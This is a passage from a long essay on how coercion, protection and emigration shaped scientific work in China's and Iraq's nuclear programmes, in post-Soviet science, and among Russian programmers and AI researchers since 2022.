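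Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran China's weapons research, appealed to the navy and the regional army commands for fish, meat and soya beans, and had them distributed to scientists and engineers. In 1961 he also sponsored rules that guaranteed researchers five-sixths of their working week for research, at a time when political meetings could take up much of it. In 1962 the premier, Zhou Enlai, took charge of a committee that could order any ministry to supply what the bomb project needed.

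This protection let the scientists argue about the physics. The Soviet Union had promised China a sample bomb, but in June 1959 it refused to deliver it, and in 1960 it withdrew its advisers. One adviser had mentioned a figure for the pressure inside an exploding bomb. Deng's group, working in Beijing with hand-cranked calculators and abacuses, repeated the calculation nine times and kept getting a different answer. Their superiors let them spend most of a year disagreeing with the only expert source they had. In 1961 Zhou Guangzhao, a theorist just back from a research centre near Moscow, showed by a separate argument that the Chinese result was right.

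China exploded an atomic bomb with a force of about 22 kilotons on 16 October 1964, and a hydrogen bomb only 32 months later, in June 1967.

### When the protection failed

By then the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies inside the party and the professions, had reached the weapons ministries. Yao Tongbin had taken a doctorate at Birmingham, worked in Germany and returned to China in 1957 to run research on missile materials. On 8 June 1968 members of a political faction at his ministry beat him to death. Zhou Enlai ordered an investigation and a list of specialists to protect, by force if necessary. These orders did not save Zhao Jiuzhang, a Berlin-trained meteorologist who had persuaded the government to build a satellite. He killed himself that October after repeated public denunciations.

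Military investigators arrived at Plant 221 in 1969 to hunt for spies, and some of the staff died by execution or suicide. Deng was among those under pressure to confess. According to his family, he was helped by Yang Chen-Ning, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist in the United States who had been his friend since their schooldays. Deng was not free to travel, but Yang was, and in 1971 he visited China and asked to see Deng. Zhou had Deng brought to Beijing, and the pressure eased.

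The violence came too late to stop the two bombs, and China still launched its satellite in April 1970, but other work suffered more. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of expert reviews of a book on nuclear programmes, Gaurav Kampani notes that the submarine-launched missile project was fully exposed to Maoist politics and took nearly two decades. He adds that it stayed slow after Mao's death, when politics had calmed down, so political interference cannot explain the whole delay.

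After Yao's death, none of his colleagues could take a job abroad, so the state kept their skills even though it had lost his.

### Two friends in prison in Baghdad

Hussain al-Shahristani studied nuclear chemistry in Toronto and became chief scientific adviser at Iraq's atomic energy organisation. *Iraq's chamber of horrors* (Fisk, 1997) recounts the story he told a British journalist in Tehran. In 1979 Saddam Hussein ordered the scientists to start work on nuclear weapons, and Shahristani objected that this would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iraq had signed. He also protested to colleagues about the arrest and execution of fellow Shia Muslims. "I thought I was crucial to their atomic energy programme," he said. On 4 December 1979 security officers called him out of a board meeting. Within an hour he was in a torture chamber, and the torture lasted 22 days.

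*Iraqi dissident*, a newspaper column (Bondoc, 2003), gives a different reason for the arrest, that Shahristani was suspected of helping to sabotage equipment from France. He was already a prisoner when Saddam's half-brother Barzan moved him to a confiscated palace with good food and films, and asked him to go back to nuclear work. Shahristani refused to build a bomb, explaining later that he knew Saddam would use any weapon against Iraqis. He went back to Abu Ghraib prison and escaped in February 1991, during the allied bombing, wearing a police uniform.

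Shahristani's closest friend at work was Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist who had trained at Birmingham and worked at CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. Jafar had returned to Iraq in 1975 after Saddam sent for him. When the police arrested Shahristani, Jafar wrote to Saddam twice to ask for his release. Intelligence officers detained Jafar in January 1980.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Imad Khadduri, a colleague, said in an interview published by MEMRI, which translates Middle Eastern media, that Jafar spent 18 months under house arrest for supporting his friend. Times Higher Education quotes another colleague, Khidhir Hamza, as insisting that Jafar agreed to work on weapons only after torture and 20 months in prison. The dates fit 20 months, but Hamza is a doubtful witness. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), the political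 scientist Dan Reiter records that Saddam's son-in-law, who had defected, called Hamza a professional liar, and that a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza concluded that he exaggerated.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor at Osiraq, outside Baghdad. That September Saddam summoned Jafar and told him to build a weapon in secret. Neither Jafar nor his friend had worked for Saddam while both were held, but Jafar now went back to work. His friend had refused much the same demand from the same jailers.

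### Promises to Saddam

Jafar relied mainly on electromagnetic separation. This method sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms, the kind a bomb needs, more sharply, so that they land in a separate collector. The machines are large and use a lot of electricity, but Iraq could hope to build them without foreign help, which Saddam had forbidden.

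In 1985 the programme's leaders promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. According to *Unclear Physics*, by the University of Oslo political scientist Braut-Hegghammer (2016), a visibly nervous Jafar gave Iraq's atomic energy commissioners a far more detailed report than usual in April 1987. He told them that the trials still gave no reliable results and that the programme would miss the deadline. Other work had made little progress because this one method had taken most of the resources. The first commissioner to respond asked whether Saddam would see the finding. Saddam did not see it. The discussion lasted for hours, and participants remembered it as the most stressful meeting of the programme.

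Everyone in the room had reason to stay silent, because they were all responsible for the promise and hiding the failure gave them more time before they were punished. Saddam knew no nuclear physics, and he had weakened the state bodies that might have checked the work because strong institutions could have threatened his power. In the Soviet project, Beria could at least compare his scientists' results with stolen American ones.

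According to *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016), the scientists then blundered by blaming another agency when they could no longer deny the delays. That agency's head was Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, and Saddam responded by putting him in charge of them. Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, though he never did. He ignored the ban on foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. In the autumn of 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, he too misled Saddam, telling him that Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb.

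Inspectors who arrived in mid-1991 found a programme much larger than foreign governments had suspected and much less advanced than Saddam had heard. The main electromagnetic plant, at Tarmiya, had room for 90 separators, of which eight were running. Electromagnetic separation had yielded between one and two kilograms of slightly enriched uranium, whereas a bomb needs around 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iraq also had one working centrifuge. The designers had not finished the explosive lenses that squeeze the uranium, or the device that starts the chain reaction. Reiter cites Jafar's 1990 estimate that Iraq would have material for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994.

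### Hymans's explanation, and Braut-Hegghammer's

Nuclear weapons programmes that began after 1970 have taken much longer than the early ones did, even though the later states could buy better equipment and read more published physics. Jacques Hymans counts seven states that set out to build a bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s, and all succeeded, in seven years on average. Of the ten that tried after 1970, three had succeeded by 2012, taking seventeen years on average.

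*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans, 2012) argues that rulers in many developing countries undermine the professionalism of their own scientists. In this theory, good management means giving scientists ample resources, letting them control how they work, and winning their commitment, usually through national pride. Threats and bonuses are poor substitutes, because people who care about professional standards lose heart when a politician overrides them. Whether a ruler interferes depends largely on the state's institutions. Scientists can get on with the job if rules and competent officials constrain the leader, but a leader who holds power personally and badly wants a bomb tends to meddle. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) adds that a leader's fading interest is often the result of a failing programme rather than its cause.

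Iraq is his example of failure. According to Hibbs (2013), who reviewed the book in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, the programme was slowly making headway until Kamel took over in May 1987, dropped the electromagnetic method in favour of centrifuges and intimidated scientists with impossible deadlines. By 1991 the centrifuges had produced no enriched uranium. China is his example of success, largely because Nie knew how to use his scientists' nationalism and professional pride and to keep politics away from them.

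Braut-Hegghammer also traces Iraq's trouble to weak institutions, but her account of what went wrong inside the programme is almost the reverse. She describes scientists who mostly ran it themselves and lost days in meetings blaming one another, while nobody above them could tell how they were doing. Progress began after the 1987 reorganisation and Kamel's foreign purchases, and Iraq would probably have had a weapon in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

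The years before Kamel are the hardest for Hymans to explain. Kampani notes that Saddam largely left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames Jafar, who preferred his own design for a key component to a proven American one and kept his teams from talking to each other. Hymans replies that Saddam "always had his fingers around his nuclear scientists' necks". That seems fair, since Jafar, who was in charge, had recently spent 20 months in custody for writing two letters. Scientists who are left alone in their daily work can still be too frightened to report that it is failing. Braut-Hegghammer has the better case on the years after 1987, because one working centrifuge and the means to make more were real progress for a programme that had started on centrifuges late.

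### Bombs, suppliers and skilled people

The evidence is mixed on whether outside pressure, rather than the treatment of its scientists, stopped Iraq. The Israeli raid is the event usually credited. Reiter argues that it caused little delay, because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium, French technicians and international inspectors would have noticed any diversion, and France could have cut off the fuel. American documents described by The Independent (2021) also suggest that the European builders had already contained the danger. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The 1991 war and the inspections and sanctions that followed ended the programme, but it had already missed its deadline by then.

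Iraq bought much equipment abroad despite export controls, including German centrifuge technology, so a shortage of equipment explains the failure only partly, at best. A shortage of people may matter more. Hamza told the Middle East Quarterly that about 200 specialists did the thinking, though his figure should be treated with the usual caution. Kampani stresses weak industry and too few trained technicians, and asks why the same regime succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons if its way of ruling was the problem. One possible reply is that those projects were easier to copy and their results easier to check, though Hymans agrees only that comparing technologies would be useful.

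China is an even harder case for the theory to explain. Kampani argues that Mao interfered in his bomb project more than Saddam did in his, yet China succeeded. Another reviewer in the roundtable, Matthew Fuhrmann, adds that Stalin's Soviet Union, where rules did little to constrain the state, ran the second most efficient nuclear programme in history. Hymans answers that institutions do not fully determine the outcome. Exceptional managers such as Nie can shield scientists, and China's programme did well when the party's more orderly faction, around President Liu Shaoqi, was stronger than Mao's. The dates fit this explanation, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a success in a lawless state can always be credited to a good manager. Hymans concedes that his measure of institutions rests on judgements that others would struggle to repeat.

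Two cases are too few to settle the matter, because China and Iraq differed in other ways. China had far more scientists and had received Soviet designs and equipment before the Sino-Soviet split, while Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War partway through its programme.

Hymans's book also covers Yugoslavia, where scientists could leave. The country began a nuclear programme in the 1940s and sent its scientists to train in the West under civilian assistance schemes, and many stayed. When Josip Broz Tito ordered a bomb after India's test in 1974, he no longer had the people to build it. Kampani doubts that anyone can tell whether they left for professional reasons or for better pay, and Fuhrmann struggles to think of another country where this happened. Still, Yugoslavia shows that a badly run programme can lose scientists it would have kept if they had been barred from leaving.

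### Staying without helping

Keeping scientists in the country does not guarantee their work, and those who are hard to replace can bargain even with a violent ruler. Shahristani went eleven years without doing research for Iraq. Braut-Hegghammer found that nuclear scientists in Muammar Gaddafi's Libya often did not turn up for work, and that the regime could not simply dismiss them because it had so few. Egyptian scientists whom Libya had hired went on strike in 1977 and apparently won better conditions.

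It is easier to notice that an expert is absent than that he is holding back his judgement. In June 1958, at the height of the Great Leap Forward, Qian Xuesen wrote an article in a Beijing newspaper in which he calculated from the energy in sunlight that fields could yield some twenty times the already inflated harvests reported at the time. It is unknown whether he believed this or thought it prudent to say so. Mao's former secretary Li Rui later recalled that Mao had cited the article to justify believing the harvest figures. Qian was an excellent missile scientist, and officials had no easy way to tell that his opinion on grain was worth less.

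The most damaging loss for a ruler may be that he stops hearing bad news. Shahristani told Bondoc that Saddam invaded Kuwait believing he would have a bomb within months and that the world could then do nothing. Shahristani was in Abu Ghraib prison at the time, so he cannot have known this first-hand. But if he was right, the commissioners who kept Jafar's report from Saddam in 1987 helped cause the war that destroyed their programme.

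## Soviet scientists after the borders opened in 1991

For more than fifty years after officials stopped Pyotr Kapitsa from returning to Cambridge, few Soviet scientists could choose to work abroad. In the early 1990s, as the Soviet Union broke up, the government lifted many of the barriers to emigration. Economists have treated this as a natural experiment, in which comparing people before and after a sudden change they had not planned for can reveal its effects. Hardly anyone had expected the Soviet state to fall, so mathematicians choosing a speciality in 1980 did not have American jobs in mind. If the barriers had been holding back people and ideas, both should have started to move once it became easier to leave.

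The effect of opening the borders is hard to isolate because state funding for science collapsed at the same time. It fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. PONARS Eurasia, a network of academics who study the region, recounts that staff at Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, had gone unpaid for more than five months when the director, Vladimir Nechai, killed himself in 1996. A physicist who left in those years might have been using the new freedom to leave, escaping poverty, or both.

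### How many left, and why

Shiltsev (2025) estimates in *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* that about half of Russia's researchers left science for business, education or technical work over the 1990s and 2000s. About 45 percent stayed in research, often with foreign grants or short contracts abroad. Only about 5 percent, or 15,000 to 20,000 people, emigrated permanently, and about 40 percent of them came from physics. The emigrants included 2,000 to 3,000 specialists in particle physics, nuclear physics and related subjects, or 5 to 7 percent of the world's researchers in those fields.

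These totals are rough. The National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996), part of an American review of aid to Russian weapons scientists, reports that Russia's statistics centre counted slightly over 2,000 emigrants a year from the science sector, at every level of education, between 1990 and 1993. The centre called the origin of the much larger published figures "a mystery". But *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (2014), by the economist Ina Ganguli, cites census estimates that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States alone in the 1990s. That is about twice what Shiltsev's figures imply, perhaps because the census includes many engineers who never did research.

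Far more Soviet scientists left research than left the country. Research employment in the former Soviet Union fell by 40 percent between 1989 and 1993. Institute directors told the National Research Council that many of their best people had taken commercial jobs inside Russia. The council judged that this had hurt Russian science more than emigration had, because so many of those people were young. Worthless salaries, rather than open borders, can explain these moves within Russia.

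For the emigrants, the two causes are harder to separate. Shiltsev calls the economic crisis the most immediate one. Emigration had slowed considerably by the mid-2010s, when Russian institutes had stabilised, even though the border was still open. This supports Shiltsev's view, although many of those who wanted to leave may have gone by then. But money was not the only reason, since about 3,000 Soviet researchers had moved to Israel in the 1970s and 1980s, long before salaries collapsed.

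Soviet scientists left in their greatest numbers under the freest government most of them had ever known, which complicates the argument that coercion drives researchers away. About 5 percent of researchers emigrated permanently when the border was open and many salaries were below subsistence. This suggests an upper limit on how many people confinement had been holding back, since freedom alone would presumably have led fewer to leave. The limit is only approximate because foreign universities had a limited number of jobs to offer. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the researchers who left, and those who got the foreign jobs were well above average.

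### The mathematicians who left

Mathematicians are the best-documented group, because the American Mathematical Society gives every author a permanent identifier and assigns every paper to a field. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) used the society's records to follow 12,224 Soviet mathematicians who published between 1970 and 1989. Of these, 1,051 worked mainly outside the former Soviet Union after 1992.

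| Group | Number | Papers per person, 1978–1991 | Papers per person, 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, moved to the United States | 336 | 17.8 | 27.2 |
| Soviet, moved elsewhere | 715 | 14.6 | 28.8 |
| Other Soviet | 11,173 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| American | 29,392 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

The emigrants made up less than 9 percent of the Soviet group but had written about 15 percent of its papers before 1992. The loss was even greater among the top mathematicians. According to Times Higher Education's *Russian maths stars are excelling abroad*, all but one of Russia's winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, were based abroad.

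The table exaggerates the difference somewhat. Borjas and Doran located people by the addresses on their papers, so a mathematician who emigrated and never published again counts as one who stayed. The yearly output of those who did stay also fell less than stories from the time suggest. It dropped by about 23 percent between the two periods, compared with about 16 percent for the Americans, and both groups were aging and retiring. Mathematics needs little equipment, however, so experimental scientists with broken apparatus may have fared much worse.

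### Ideas that had stayed behind

The Soviet government had restricted the movement of ideas as well as people. Mathematicians needed special permission to publish abroad, and officials opened their letters. After Victor Kac defected in 1977, he and his former adviser, who had stayed in the Soviet Union, published their joint work under Italian pseudonyms to avoid asking permission. Even at the end of the Soviet period, Moscow's international exchange had only 16 telephone circuits for calls to the United States.

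Soviet and American mathematicians had come to specialize in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet authors published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 on statistics. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

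After 1990 the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. The share that went to Soviet papers from before the collapse also rose, to about 40 percent above its earlier trend. American publishers had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but many Americans had not read them. In 1962, for example, NASA announced the discovery of a radiation belt that Soviet rockets had found in 1959 and translated journals had already described.

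*Immigration and Ideas* (Ganguli, 2015) tested whether Soviet scientists' arrival in the United States helped their ideas spread there. It paired the emigrants' Soviet-era papers with similar control papers. After the scientists moved, American citations to their old papers rose relative to the controls. The increase was most likely for high-impact papers and for papers that Americans could already get. Some papers had been available for years, but Americans read them only after the scientists arrived. A state that confines its researchers may therefore lose influence and credit abroad even if it lets them publish, though the study doesn't show that their work at home gets worse.

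The United States gained less from the newcomers than one might expect. Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier work matched the Soviet mix of fields. One of their measures is a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. They then estimated an equation of this form:

papers per year = person + year + experience + θ × (after 1992 × *r*)

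The person and year terms account for lasting differences between mathematicians and changes that affected all of them. θ then measures how much more output changed after 1992 for Americans who worked on Soviet-style problems than for other Americans. For an American whose interests matched the Soviet mix perfectly, the estimate was −0.133 papers a year, or about 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years, which is a third of the American average of 6.8. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the closest match was Avner Friedman, with an *r* of 0.63, which implies a loss of about 1.4 papers.

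American universities had a limited number of posts, so the Soviet emigrants displaced American mathematicians. New American mathematics PhDs faced 12 percent unemployment in 1991. The emigrants' papers roughly made up for the ones Americans no longer wrote, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total grew much. Russia lost many of its best mathematicians without a matching rise in American output. A field with money for new posts might have absorbed the emigrants with less harm.

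Opportunities abroad also shrank with time. *Selling the Stock, Not the Cream* (2026) compares Soviet-trained scientists who reached the West between about 1992 and 1996 with those who arrived after about 2000. The later group had more modest careers and more often worked outside universities. One possible reason is that Soviet science lost its strategic importance after the Cold War, so institutions were less willing to hire people who knew it.

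### Five hundred dollars

In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would give $100 million to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. To distribute the first grants quickly, his foundation used a simple rule. Basic scientists could apply for $500 in cash if they had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, and had spent no more than three months of that year working abroad. The $500 was about a year's salary. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011), an early draft of a study of the programme, mentions scientists who were earning $7 a month.

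The three-paper rule also made it possible to measure the grants' effect. Scientists with two qualifying papers were much like those with three but could not get the grant, so a jump in later results between the two groups is probably due to the money. In the published version, Ganguli (2017) found that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cut-off, kept people in science and had lasting effects. More than 28,000 scientists received grants, which cost about $14 million in total. The results do not show how the grants affected star researchers, who were well above the cut-off.

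In the 2011 draft, the $500 grants seem to have reduced emigration only among scientists in Moscow, while elsewhere they mainly kept scientists from giving up science. A further $1,000 for the research teams of top-ranked scientists seems to have made emigration easier, probably by keeping the team leaders productive enough to get jobs abroad later. So grants can both give researchers a reason to stay and improve their chances of leaving. Still, if one year's salary could change what so many people did, low pay must explain a good part of the losses of the early 1990s.

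### Paying weapons scientists to stay at home

Western governments worried most about people who could build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons for someone else. In February 1992, US Secretary of State James Baker and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded it, and it opened in 1994, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010). The centre, based in Moscow, paid weapons scientists to do civilian research at the institutes where they already worked, so they could earn a living without moving.

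The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) reports that about 12,500 people were receiving some salary from the International Science and Technology Center by March 1996. In the closed city of Sarov, the centre supported some 1,200 scientists for about half their time. American government auditors pointed out that the scientists might spend the other half on weapons. The centre's officials answered that their aim had always been to reduce the risk that scientists would sell their knowledge, not to end all weapons work. But the auditors had a point, because grants that kept bomb designers from going to Iran also helped Russia retain them.

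Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, examined whether Western aid reduced the danger of Russian scientists going to work for such states. They surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes and found that about a fifth would consider working in a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. According to the Wilson Center summary, 12 percent of those who had received a Western grant would consider it, compared with 25 percent of those who had not. Past weapons work made no difference. Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, which suggests that many Russian scientists accepted some limits on mobility as legitimate.

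This evidence is weaker than the Soros study's. Grant recipients may have had better prospects than other scientists, and so less reason to consider such a job even without a grant. The ISTC programme also paid for the survey, and Russia's atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so they could not question the bomb designers.

An earlier survey by the Carnegie Endowment (2001) did reach Sarov and other nuclear cities. More than 62 percent of employees there earned less than $50 a month, but only 14 percent of the experts said they would like to work outside Russia. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few weapons scientists had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. However, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, Igor Domaradskij, a former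 director of the biological weapons laboratory at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy.

In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC without giving a reason. By then the centre had allocated $836 million. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* links the decision to Russian scientists' loss of political influence. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the centre moved to Astana, Kazakhstan.

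### What isolation costs those who stay

Scientists who stayed in Russia in the 1990s gained foreign contacts just as they lost their funding, so their experience cannot show what isolation does. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied an earlier case in which scientists stayed where they were but lost touch with colleagues abroad. The First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept Germans out of many international conferences until 1926.

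Date stamps in Harvard's library show that one German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the First World War and about 500 days in 1917. The share of citations that went to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85 percent. Citations to the other camp's pre-war papers did not fall disproportionately, so scientists probably failed to cite the newer work because they had not seen it, not because they were hostile.

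Because war disrupts science in many other ways, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists according to where the best research in their field had come from, rather than simply comparing output before and after 1914. American biochemists had relied on leading work from the other camp, while American biologists had relied on leading work from home. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, but after 1914 the biochemists' yearly output of papers fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. The general pattern remained when the researchers allowed for separate trends in each field within each camp, and when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found no sign that the scientists who had depended on foreign work were more likely to have died.

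In absolute terms, output fell 5 to 15 times more among scientists with above-average productivity than among the rest. Scientists who had depended on foreign work also produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations. A government that isolates its scientists may therefore do the most damage to the work of those it most wants to keep.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a field whose papers are free online. The 30 percent figure combines the effects of late journals, cancelled conferences and broken personal contacts, and the study cannot separate them. The internet has removed the delay in getting papers, and Iaria and colleagues say the main difficulty today is finding the best work among the millions of papers published each year. Personal contact probably helps with that, since Ganguli found that even Soviet papers that were already accessible gained American readers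 once their authors arrived. A researcher who cannot travel may therefore be slow to learn which papers matter, even with immediate access to them.

A travel ban should also do less damage in a country that produces much of a field's leading research than in one that imports most of it. American biologists lost less than biochemists because they had relied less on research from the other camp. But the study deals with knowledge that scientists were willing to publish. If a foreign laboratory keeps its methods secret, freely available papers won't reveal them, and the surest way to learn them is to work there or hire someone who has.

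## Russian AI researchers since the invasion of Ukraine

The scientists who left Russia in the 1990s were mostly escaping poverty, under the freest government they had known. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, conditions were nearly the reverse. People could go to prison for criticising the war, but most scientists and programmers could still leave. If coercion drives away people with good alternatives, the effect should be visible in wartime Russia, but it will be hard to separate from the effects of war, sanctions and conscription.

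### Two waves of departures

Arthur Zalevsky, a bioinformatician, had been looking for a research post in the United States for about a year when the invasion began. Research Professional News reported in 2022 that he found one in San Francisco in the first week of March, flew to Turkey the next day, and went on to Serbia to apply for an American visa. He said he was worried only about a new iron curtain. His fear that the border would close made him hurry, although it stayed open.

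The second wave began on 21 September, when President Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation of reservists, the first call-up since the Second World War. Some flights out of the country sold out. Most software professionals are young men, so programmers had a clear reason to leave. The Bell, an independent Russian business outlet, estimated that at least 650,000 people from all professions had left since 2022 and not returned by July 2024. Mironenko reports in *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?* that 43 percent of the 8,500 emigrants in one survey worked in tech.

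### What happened to Russia's software developers

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers who have left Russia, but *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs 2022) is a good study of a closely related group, programmers who use GitHub, the largest website for collaborating on open-source software. An earlier census had identified about 1.1 million developers worldwide who made at least 100 commits (saved contributions of code) to public projects in 2019 and 2020, and had determined where about half of them were as of February 2021. Wachs selected about 45,000 who listed a location in Russia, Belarus, Ukraine or ten other countries in the region on their profiles, and checked those profiles again in June and November 2022.

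| Location in February 2021 | Developers | New country by June 2022 | New country by November 2022 | No valid location by November | Profile deleted by November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 15,543 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Belarus | 2,343 | 12.2% | 16.8% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Ukraine | 6,939 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Ten comparison countries | 19,808 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

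By November, about 11 percent of developers from Russia listed a new country, four times the share in the comparison countries. Judging by those neighbouring countries, nearly 3 percent would have moved anyway, so at least 8 percent probably left because of the war and its consequences. Some of those who removed their location had probably left too, and in *Measuring Russian Brain Drain in Real Time* Wachs suggests an upper bound of about one in four developers from Russia. But developers who stayed and wanted foreign clients also had reason to remove their location.

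The developers who left had been more productive than those who still listed a Russian location, averaging 418 commits against 301. The medians were closer, at 204 and 171. Those who left were 11.1 percent of the developers but had made 14 percent of the contributions.

Developers who left Russia were also better connected than those who stayed. Wachs counted two developers as collaborators if they had contributed to the same project. Those who left had an average of 3.6 Russian collaborators, compared with 1.4 for those who stayed, and 43 percent had foreign collaborators, compared with 24 percent. They accounted for one in five links between Russian developers and developers in other countries.

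To find out how central they were, Wachs removed the leavers from the Russian network and measured how far the rest fell apart:

*H* = −(1 / log *N*) × Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of developers in the network and *pᵢ* is the share of them in the *i*-th connected group. *H* is 0 if everyone is in one group and 1 if nobody is linked to anybody. He then removed the same number of developers at random, 1,000 times. Removing the developers who really left fragmented the network much more, with a result 5.6 standard deviations above the random average. The finding held when he used only projects with ten or fewer contributors, where people are more likely to have worked together.

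The study has some weaknesses. The first snapshot dates from a year before the invasion, so some of the moves were unrelated to it. Developers report their own locations, and someone in Moscow may have commercial reasons to claim to be in Belgrade. The data stop in November 2022, too early to capture many returns, and they cover only people who write public code, which leaves out much corporate and military work.

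Ukraine is a useful comparison because it barred most men of military age from leaving. Only 4.2 percent of its developers listed a new country, even though they were under bombardment. Wachs thinks the ban or a widespread wish to defend the country may explain this. If the ban was the reason, then an exit control kept skilled people in a country they had strong reasons to leave, at least for the first nine months of the war.

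### Privileges for programmers, prison for physicists

The Russian government tried to persuade its programmers to stay. In March 2022 Putin signed a decree that gave approved IT companies tax relief and cheap loans, promised their staff subsidised mortgages, and offered their young employees a deferment of military service. When mobilisation began in September, the defence ministry exempted graduates in certain technical jobs at approved companies. By December, according to Wachs, the government estimated that up to 10 percent of IT specialists had left.

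Few other Russians got such terms. This is roughly what the theory of mobility predicts, since programmers could find work abroad more easily than bus drivers. But the draft exemption protected people only while they stayed in an approved job. It gave them a reason to remain in Russia and made resigning riskier, which reduced their freedom to change employers.

After the invasion, an AI engineer with no security clearance and no draft summons could still leave Russia, because the state did not bring back Soviet exit permits for scientists or programmers in general. A 1996 law lets the state bar people who know state secrets from going abroad for years at a time, and since 2023 a man who has received a draft summons may not leave.

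Scientists in military fields faced much harsher treatment. In the year before May 2023, the authorities arrested three researchers from the Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Siberia on suspicion of treason. They had worked on hypersonic flight, which is faster than five times the speed of sound. Chemistry World's *Exodus of scientists from Russia has passed 50,000 since 2018* summarises an open letter in which their colleagues said the three had only spoken at international seminars, published in good journals and joined international projects, as conscientious scientists must. Courts have since sentenced two of them, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, to 14 and 15 years in prison respectively. The trials were closed, so outsiders cannot check the charges.

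The letter, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia Has Lost 50K Scientists in 5 Years* (2023), also reported that the best students were refusing to join the institute, the best young employees were leaving science, and whole lines of research were closing because staff were afraid to work on them. The writers wanted their colleagues released, so they had reason to stress the damage. Still, the letter is some of the most direct testimony available that coercion deprives a state of expertise it wants. The young people it describes had not necessarily left Russia, since they could avoid the danger by choosing a different career.

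*Putin's hostility to scientists is causing Russian brain drain*, an opinion article from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, counts a dozen physicists in fields related to hypersonics who have been arrested for treason since 2015. Orlova (2026), in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*, gives a wider count of at least 40 scientists in detention, 14 of them charged with treason. Olga Orlova runs T-invariant, an outlet for Russian academics at home and in exile that campaigns for academic freedom. She also describes a newer kind of case, in which the FSB security service has experts find fault with a scientist's research reports, then accuses the scientist of embezzling the grant.

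Over 9,000 scientists signed an open letter against the war in February 2022, and Orlova reports that FSB officers were still pressing signatories to withdraw their names four years later. One signatory was Ilya Inishev, a philosopher at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a leading Moscow university. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reports that HSE dismissed him in December 2022 because his comments on the war had damaged its reputation, and that he moved to Germany in April 2023. According to Orlova, repression of scientists grew much worse after some 10,000 academics left. The timing fits Hirschman's view that a regime gains in the short run when its dissenters emigrate, though the war was also becoming harsher in other ways.

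The state has restricted researchers' foreign contacts more systematically than their travel. Since June 2025, a law has required FSB approval for foreigners to take part in listed kinds of research. Russia has also declared at least 18 Western universities and academic programmes "undesirable", including Stanford and Berkeley, and anyone who works for such an organisation risks up to five years in prison. A Russian AI researcher can therefore leave for a job at Stanford but may not be able to return safely.

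### How many scientists left

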